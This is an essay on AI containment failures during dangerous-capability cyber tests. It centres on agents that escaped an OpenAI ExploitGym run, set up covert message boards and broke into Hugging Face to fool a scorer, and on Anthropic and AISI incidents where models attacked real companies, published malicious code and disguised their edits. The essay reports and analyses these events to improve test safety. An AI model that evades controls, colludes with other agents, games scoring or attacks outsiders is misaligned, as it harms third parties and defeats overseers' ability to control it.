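# How AI labs should weigh known containment failures before testing models for dangerous capabilities

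## Why labs run dangerous tests and what keeps them contained

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to build a weapon. Labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, run these tests before releasing a new one. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them, usually under the name "evaluations". The results help a lab decide whether to release the model, who may use it and what protections it needs. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) compares the practice to the risk assessment behind safety standards for food, drugs, airliners and cars.

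Testing an AI model differs from crash-testing a car because the model might escape the test. Labs now test agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each one. In a hacking test, the skill being measured is also the one an agent would need to escape. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models got past the controls around one such test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

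### A task from ExploitGym

The test running that July was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method) that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. University researchers designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staff are among its co-authors. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a lot of work. An input that crashes a program shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker who wants control of the machine still has to work out how the program lays out its memory, gain access step by step and get around defences built to stop such attacks.

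Each task in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent the source code of a vulnerable program, an input that triggers the flaw and a short description of the flaw. A copy of the program runs in a separate environment, to which the agent can send requests as an ordinary user could. That environment also holds a "flag", a hidden string that no legitimate request will return. To read the flag, the agent has to make the program run code with privileges the agent should not have, so a correct flag is proof of a break-in. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the flaw it was given rather than an easier route.

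Of these 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. Each comes from a real flaw that the software's developers had fixed before the researchers included it. With standard defences off and two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Those scores date from May 2026, and the labs have built stronger models since.

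### Why testers reduce the safeguards

Labs train models for public use to refuse some requests. They also block dangerous exchanges with separate filters (often called classifiers) and give the models standing instructions on how to behave. A model with reduced safeguards is one that testers run without some or all of these safeguards.

The ExploitGym results show why testers want to turn a model's filters off. With OpenAI's default filters off, GPT-5.5 broke into 120 targets by the intended route. When Wang and colleagues switched the filters back on, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards an exploit. A lab that had tested only the filtered version would have wrongly concluded that the model could not attack anything.

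A lab needs to know the upper limit of a model's ability because that limit determines how strong the release safeguards must be. OpenAI gives this reason for running ExploitGym without its production filters. Safeguards also fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which argues for testing models both with and without their safeguards, lists some of the ways: users find wording that gets around a refusal, further training removes the refusals, or someone gains unauthorised access to the underlying model and runs it without filters. A lab that has never tested a model without its safeguards cannot estimate how much harm any of these failures would cause.

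Even the unfiltered score is probably too low. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats such results as lower bounds, since better prompting or supporting software may bring out abilities that the testers missed, so it recommends wide safety margins. Models also tend to keep some of their trained restraint when filters are removed. Wang and colleagues used access programmes that removed filters, but GPT-5.4 still declined 36 of the tasks on safety grounds.

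Removing a model's safeguards for a test makes the test riskier, because filters that would stop a criminal from using the model would also stop the model from doing damage. The models in the July intrusion ran without OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards, its standing instructions or its automatic review of actions, and the company says its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. A lab that tests this way removes a layer of protection when it gives an agent a hacking assignment, so the test environment has to compensate. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and said the change was in the models' capability.

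### What containment consists of

Containment covers all the measures that keep a test's effects within intended limits. The best known is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to hold everything the model does. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model itself runs outside the sandbox. A control program, also outside, passes the model's commands into the sandbox, so that they take effect only there. A test can be strict about one aspect of isolation and lax about another, and the institute separates three: which tools the agent may use, how well the setup protects the host machine, and what the agent can reach over a network.

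Few agents work in complete isolation from the network. An agent that has to build and attack real software needs compilers, libraries and other tools. It fetches many of them as it works, and testers often cannot predict which ones it will need. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by sending all traffic through a gatekeeper that allowed connections only to a short list of software sources. OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied software packages, so that test machines would not have to contact public sites directly. It also allowed some workloads limited browsing through a controlled cache.

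Other testers have opened the connection wider to make the test realistic. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went well beyond their task and used that access to act against real people. Every connection that testers permit is a tool for the agent and also a possible way out. At OpenAI, the package service itself became the agents' main route to the internet. If testers close the connection, the score measures only what an attacker could do without downloading anything.

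Containment also includes monitoring, in case the barriers fail. People or software watch the agent's actions, its network traffic and often its written reasoning. A monitor that judges each command separately can approve a long series of steps that are harmful together but each look innocent. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that oversight of an agent's full sequence of actions should be standard.

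Someone must also be able to stop the run. Shevlane and colleagues asked in 2023 for "rapid response" systems that could disable a model's actions and cut its connections to other software. Stopping a run requires authority as well as technical means, because an alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it and is allowed to act on it. Otherwise monitoring does little more than give investigators a good record. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July intrusion that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

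### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it takes a harmful action when it has the chance. Shevlane and colleagues divide testing into one family of tests for each, because a model can score high on one and low on the other. A model that is excellent at hacking and does only what its user wants is still dangerous if that user is a criminal. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* likewise notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without departing from what its developers and users intend.

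ExploitGym is meant to measure capability, but any score also partly reflects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues found in the records that the newer model frequently stopped early because it had decided the flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 may have been the better hacker but less persistent, and the score alone can't show whether it was.

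Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but 69 and 90 of these, respectively, didn't count toward their official totals because the agents had broken in through a flaw other than the one assigned. Usually they came across a more useful weakness nearby. Occasionally an agent decided that the assigned flaw led nowhere and looked for something else to attack. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of skill. It is also modest evidence about propensity, since an agent that finds its assigned path closed may look for another, though doing so inside a sandbox does no harm.

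Experts disagreed about what the July intrusion showed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in effect that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. For anyone planning a test, Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. Whether the agent had goals of its own matters a good deal for how a lab trains its next model, but the company it broke into suffers the same intrusion either way.

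To plan containment, a lab needs to estimate both how capable a model is and how likely it is to stray. A very capable model that rarely strays may stay behind a weak barrier for months, so its good behaviour is almost no evidence of the barrier's strength. If a less capable model keeps trying to get past the barrier and failing, the lab should take that as a warning that a more capable successor might succeed.

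### Two ways to go wrong

A lab can harm someone by running a test, or it can release a model whose abilities it never properly measured. Harm from a test falls on outsiders who did not agree to take part and may not know a test is under way. This harm is comparatively easy to see afterwards because there is a victim, a date and a record of what the agent did. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI had been lucky that its agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

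Harm from releasing a model whose dangerous capabilities were never measured is harder to trace. The lab has to guess how strong its safeguards should be and may make them too weak. The damage comes later, through many users, and nothing connects it to the cancelled test. A lab can also misjudge its safeguards when it tests diligently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less rigorous. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a thorough test. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan also told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise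 them.

Reducing the risk of one of these errors tends to increase the risk of the other. Cancelling a test doesn't make the model less capable, and the lab's employees may already be using it for their work. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that even this internal use could require testing first. A lab can avoid the dilemma for a while by neither testing nor releasing, and OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Doing so causes delays in an industry that competes on release dates.

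### When the test itself became the worry

Before 2026, published work on these tests dealt far more with interpreting results than with the harm a test might cause, though that risk was known. Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed four hazards of testing for extreme risks, the last of which was harm during the test itself. They warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could result in the model doing so, and they asked testers to establish safety protocols "where necessary". The warning takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about how results should inform decisions on training and release.

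When the AI Security Institute released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, it said its main concern was accidental damage to infrastructure and treated deliberate attacks on the sandbox by misaligned models as a research topic. By March 2026 it was warning that more advanced agents might find and exploit weaknesses in sandboxes, and it had built a benchmark to measure whether they could. In May, The Decoder reports, the testing organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied internal models and information for the study. The ExploitGym paper appeared the same month. Its ethics statement is mainly about the misuse of attack skills, and the paper's account of network restrictions is one paragraph in the final appendix.

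The July intrusion drew attention to containment. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. An open letter in October drew 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It asked labs to keep models with hacking abilities off the internet by default, at least at first, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

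Few people now dispute that labs have a general duty to contain their tests. It is harder to decide what a lab should do when it knows that its models have already crossed a boundary its testers meant to hold, and a high-risk test, perhaps of a stronger model, is next on the schedule. The lab can go ahead as planned, go ahead under stricter controls that may change what the test measures, or wait and delay any release that depends on the result. OpenAI was in this position in the first week of July 2026, and it has since conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

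## What OpenAI knew before it resumed cyber tests in July 2026

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, 2026, about six weeks after some of its employees had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, adds an outside view, but mainly of the week after the tests resumed.

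Two models took part in the July intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. OpenAI never meant to release it, and only a few employees used it. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 (IM1), and METR calls it HPIM.

### Late May: agents find one another

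The first signs came from training runs, in which a model attempts a very large number of tasks and OpenAI reinforces whatever earns a high score. On May 8 an agent needed linked files to complete a spreadsheet, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a stray file. Four days later another agent that was missing a file used the same service to leave a note asking whether any other agent had the file.

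By May 13 other agents had found such notes and were writing their own. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but they were now sharing messages. OpenAI had given them all the same login to the package service, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw. On May 26 agents exploited a flaw in the service and reached the internet through it.

OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, namely an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. The company doesn't name the team or say whom the team told, and it describes no pause, repair or formal incident afterward. Agents went on using the message board until the package service broke down in July.

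Agents also acted against outsiders on May 26, six weeks before the restart, though OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed at the time. In an unrelated research workload, agents allowed to browse through a controlled cache found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had left exposed online. The agents used them to create a repository and run a small application on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

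The team or its managers could have paused the training runs, withdrawn the shared login or opened an incident with the security staff. Withdrawing the login was practical, since OpenAI did it within about a day in July. A pause would have delayed research. A short written report to the security staff would have taken almost no effort and left a record for later responders to find.

Acting in May might also have changed the model. OpenAI says IM1 was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were both available. It later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and it thinks this probably helped the model come up with the idea of a message board in July. If so, closing the leak by rebuilding the package service in July could not undo what the model had already learned from it.

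### June 27: an alert during a hacking test

The same behaviour appeared in a cyber test on June 26, when agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. An agent running on IM1 created an account there to keep that access. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

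OpenAI has not published their reasons. One possible reason is that people who monitor hacking tests presumably get used to alerts that turn out to be agents doing their assignment. Scanning would look like part of the assignment at first. But the responders had already found agents communicating with each other and moving through a shared service, and an ExploitGym task requires neither. This was a containment failure regardless of what the agents were trying to achieve.

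The staff could have stopped the run and lost some of its results, cut it off from the package service, or let it continue while someone examined the service for damage. An examination might well have found the administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening. Instead, the agents kept their control for eight more days, and by June 29 they could run their own code on the service.

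If that run had been stopped, then before restarting it somebody would have had to find out what the agents had been doing, and the findings might have reached the people who led the response a week later. Stopping it would not by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the July runs were separate and their agents got out through a different flaw.

### July 4 to 7: repair and restart

OpenAI discovered the compromise because the agents overloaded the package service, which went down late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and added software that could run commands. Together, these meant that someone had gained administrator-level control.

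OpenAI reacted quickly. On July 5 it took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6 it removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the route that had given agents administrator rights and limited the kinds of request that agents could send. It also brought a rebuilt version of the service online and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI told METR that it paused some evaluations in the meantime.

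This was a competent response to a compromised server. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says that the board's existence, and the significance of agents communicating with one another, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. OpenAI does not mention in either of its documents that anyone read the agents' written reasoning before the tests resumed.

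OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. The company does not say who or what made them, or whether anyone noticed at the time. If they came from agents, they were some evidence that the repair worked, but also evidence that the models were still trying to make outside connections.

METR reports that OpenAI approved the restart on July 7. Researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. OpenAI has not said who gave the approval or what that person had read.

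OpenAI had several alternatives to resuming the tests, including waiting until someone had studied the June runs. It later showed METR the transcript of the agent that it believes was the first to gain administrator access. In that transcript, the agent also discovers a message board and discusses instructions from another agent. Finding the transcript among so many might have taken days, but it would have changed the leaders' understanding of the problem.

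OpenAI could also have tested GPT-5.6 Sol and left IM1 out for the time being. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on IM1. OpenAI did not intend to release that model, so postponing its tests would have delayed research without directly delaying a product. Or OpenAI could have started with a small batch of agents and had people watch it closely for a day.

### July 8 to 20: from restart to discovery

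The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By six minutes past midnight, agents had reached the internet again through a weakness in the rebuilt package service that the repair had not covered. By the following afternoon, agents had set up a new way to leave each other messages, and late that evening one of them started the board that the others would use for the attack.

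On July 9 OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's connection to the internet, and the agent found a way around them. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Agents began extracting information from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

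OpenAI made no decision about any of this because nobody there knew about it, and it kept launching agents. METR's data shows more sets starting on July 10 and 11, after the first agents had got out, and many of the new agents joined the board. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

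The attack shrank without OpenAI's intervention. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned about a week after the breach that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

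The discovery began at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely that day and told the public about the incident on July 21.

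The order of events on July 19 and 20 matters for judging the earlier decisions, because OpenAI began stopping the tests before it suspected any connection with Hugging Face. Evidence of misconduct inside its own network was enough to make it act. OpenAI also had such evidence on June 27 and July 5, although by July 19 the damage was greater and the agents had already compromised the package service once.

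### What METR and Redwood could establish

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board between July 8 and 13 and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

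METR and Redwood found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. Early press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would fail them for not using the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on July 8 and received full marks.

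Much of this was visible in the agents' reasoning, where they wrote openly about finding other agents and deceiving the scorer, and acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. More than 50 agents posted over a thousand messages within three hours, so a person or a monitor reading even a small sample from the first evening would have had a good chance of seeing it.

The investigation provides much less information about what OpenAI knew. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the training incidents in May. Nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Forlini describes the remit as covering only July 7 to 13, which is slightly narrower than the formal terms but close to what the investigators examined in practice. The remit also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards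 had worked, the later compromise of its own systems, its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

METR discloses other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though METR says no unmarked removal affected its conclusions. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

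They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. Their findings about the agents are fairly strong, with some uncertainty in the numbers, but they cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's claim about what its leaders understood on July 5. The public has only OpenAI's own account of that.

### Who knew what

"OpenAI knew" can mean that one team had seen something, or that the people responsible for a decision had that information when they made it. The table distinguishes these two meanings for each fact and marks what OpenAI discovered only when it investigated the breach.

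| True by July 7 | Someone at OpenAI | Leaders of the July 5 response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were leaving each other messages | Knew from late May; responders found it again on June 27 | Did not know, according to OpenAI |
| Agents had reached the internet without permission | Knew from late May | OpenAI has not said |
| An ExploitGym run had been moving through the internal network | Knew from June 27 | OpenAI has not said |
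| Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Knew from July 5 | Knew from July 5 |
| The package service had further flaws that agents could use | Found after the breach | Found after the breach |
| Training had reinforced probing and unauthorised communication | Found after the breach | Found after the breach |

The first row is the most awkward for OpenAI. Its responders identified the message board on June 27, but eight days later the leaders of another response involving the same package service did not know the board existed. OpenAI doesn't explain how the information got lost. The responders may have recorded it somewhere the leaders did not look, or described it as a detail of a network alert that needed no further action.

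OpenAI has not said whether the leaders knew that agents had already been online. Its statement about them covers only the message board and the importance of agents communicating. The company adds that nobody yet understood the wider implications of the board and the unintended internet access, but the leaders could have known about the access without understanding its implications.

Some facts may not have been available on July 7, and nobody had looked for them. OpenAI reviewed past training runs only after the breach, and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the July board.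 Agents were most likely to look for a workaround when they were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible.

Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. They said this after the breach, when the company was already reconstructing events, so it doesn't show that they knew about the tendency in May or that any of them could have connected it with a cyber test in July.

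### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published a technical report and a post on August 26. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". The two sentences are otherwise almost identical, and both mention the benefit of hindsight.

By writing that it "could have" and "should have" responded earlier, OpenAI concedes that the signals were strong enough to act on and that it failed to act. The post also lists weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated and responded to early warnings among the causes of the incident. OpenAI has since announced new rules for escalation, but its technical report says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Neither document specifies which signals OpenAI means or what it should have done earlier. It could mean that it should have stopped the June 27 run or that it should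 have halted a training programme in May, which would be very different admissions.

The company had reason to choose its words carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that same week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. It is unclear whether this explains the difference between the two sentences. On the evidence OpenAI has published, "should have" is the more accurate wording, at least for June 27, because responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing and stopping one test run would have caused little disruption.

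### Did OpenAI ignore the warnings?

Axios reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, claiming that by late May OpenAI already knew that models under test were using a security flaw to get online. OpenAI admitted less than that. The May incidents happened in training, and the company says that a team saw disallowed internet access, but not that the team understood how the agents got it. OpenAI wrote that the signals could have led to an earlier response, not that they could have prevented the breach.

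"Ignored" fits some of these decisions better than others. It may fit late May, when people noticed something and no visible action followed. On June 27 staff investigated the alert and understood a good part of it, but made a poor judgement. On July 5 responders took extensive action quickly, but they treated the compromise as a fault in a piece of software. Axios' wording is more accurate, provided that "failed to act" does not cover the July repair.

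The May signal must have been less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI trains models at enormous scale, and its staff must see odd behaviour all the time. A fair judgement of the team would require knowing how many similar observations turned out not to matter, and OpenAI has not published that number. There is less reason to make this allowance for the response on June 27, because by then the responders had a confirmed case of agents in a hacking test misusing a shared internal service, rather than an isolated oddity.

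The restart on July 7 is the easiest decision to judge because the case against it depends only on what the leaders already knew. They knew that agents had taken administrator control of a service that the agents should only have been able to download from. They knew that the flaw was new to the software's maker, because they had just reported it, and that they had found the compromise after the service crashed. Agents that had just found one unknown flaw in complicated software might easily find a second, even though the leaders could not have predicted which weakness it would be or that Hugging Face would be the victim.

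After an ordinary break-in, a company can close the route the intruder used but has no control over the intruder. OpenAI did have control, and after closing the route it started the intruder again on the same benchmark, with access to the same software. Its leaders could fairly say that they had fixed every weakness they knew of, and that no lab can wait for proof that a sandbox is perfect. This is a good argument for resuming the tests at some point, but a weak one for launching tens of thousands of agents, including IM1, two days after discovering the compromise and with no monitor reading their reasoning.

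## What different containment failures show

OpenAI's July intrusion was the first of several containment failures that testers made public in the summer of 2026. By mid-September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found agents targeting real people during one of its tests. Press accounts tended to describe these events in the same terms. Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of a test environment in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not escape. A lab planning its next test needs to know which description is right, because fixing a barrier that a model defeated requires different work from closing a connection that was already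 open.

### Four questions

A lab can classify a containment failure by asking:

1. Was there a working barrier?
2. Did the model get past it, or had the testers left the way open, by mistake or on purpose?
3. Did the testers tell the model to try?
4. Did the model show that it knew the action was out of scope?

The state of the barrier shows how good the infrastructure was. A model that defeats a working barrier has also demonstrated a capability, but finding an open connection demonstrates very little. If the testers told the model to try to break out, its attempt is not evidence of what it would do unasked. What the model knew is the most informative about its propensity, but also the hardest to establish. An agent that attacks a stranger's server because it thinks the server is part of the exercise may stop once corrected, while one that already knows the server is outside the exercise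 may continue.

### Left open by mistake: Anthropic and Irregular

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, all in tests that Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, which the original search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

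In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. The prompts stated that Claude had no access to the internet, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to it. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

The four models behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised in its reasoning that the site was real, but generally assumed the company was part of the exercise. It extracted credentials and customer data, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account.

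Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It still held that view while looking for money to buy a phone number, which it would not normally need in a simulated exercise.

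In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target offline and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. The model tried the command seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

An internal research model was the only one that stopped because it recognised that its target was real. Its assigned machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it looked for a replacement. After lengthy testing, it wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real, declared it out of scope and ended the attack without anyone intervening.

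In July, Anthropic cited a run in which a model stopped, though only after breaking in, as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. By September this evidence looked weaker, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

These incidents are strong evidence of weak infrastructure. Nobody had properly checked that the test environment was offline, or noticed the fault for months. The incidents are not evidence of how well a sealed sandbox would have contained the models, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that the models did not need to hack their way out.

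Containment failures also contain evidence about propensity, though it differs by model. Opus 4.7 did not ask whether it had permission, and an explicit ban completely stopped the behaviour when Anthropic replayed the run, so unclear instructions explain a good part of what it did. They explain less of what Mythos 5 did, because that model had already concluded that its plan would be wrong on the real internet.

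OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that a misconfiguration in the same test environment had given its models internet access too. Irregular had told OpenAI about the problem a few days earlier. One of the models attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Models from two labs made nearly the same mistake, which is further evidence that the test environment was at fault. It also suggests that Claude is not the only model willing to attack whatever resembles the target.

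### Left open on purpose: the AISI runs

In the AISI test, the models had internet access by design, and the developers' cyber filters were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a hacking challenge in a total of 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

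In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook a public open-source project for part of the challenge and submitted malicious code to it. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

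GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less aggressive. OpenAI reports that the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could have reached, although the setup did not work.

AISI discovered these failures on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It ended every run within an hour and has found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

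The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break through it. AISI had no comparable barrier between the agents and the rest of the world. Its staff had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by AISI's own account, did not reconsider it quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

The instructions were incomplete as well. OpenAI says that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but AISI had not told the agents what they could do on the open internet. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes a passage from AISI's technical report saying that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its limits. Neither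 fault fully explains the behaviour, because agents did the same thing in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task.

The five other models made the remaining 44 attempts and took no unsanctioned actions, so an open connection alone was not enough to produce an attack. But those models may have been less capable, and the runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what others had left behind. The AISI case is therefore evidence of a permissive design, poor monitoring, incomplete instructions and, at least in Mythos 5, a propensity to target outsiders when the assigned route fails. It does not show whether Mythos 5 would have tried to bypass a closed connection.

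### Told to escape: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape in a red-team exercise, in which testers attack their own defences to find weaknesses. If a model succeeds in such an exercise, the barrier is too weak for a model of that ability, but the success is not evidence that the model would have tried without being told to. If the model also does something beyond its instructions, the lab should examine it like any other out-of-scope action.

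A failed attempt is only modest reassurance, because the same test may later run thousands of times and one run may find what a short exercise missed. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and it now wants outside testers to do so at length before an evaluation begins.

Some public accounts give too little detail to classify the failure. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* includes a case involving Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. That description suggests an infrastructure failure, but a lab would also need to know whether the model got past any safeguards, what its instructions were and what it understood.

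### What the model knew

Anthropic first concluded, in July, that its models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the internet was a simulation, because they had called it one in their reasoning. It withdrew that conclusion in September, after showing other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run. Those copies mostly recognised the evidence as coming from real systems. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

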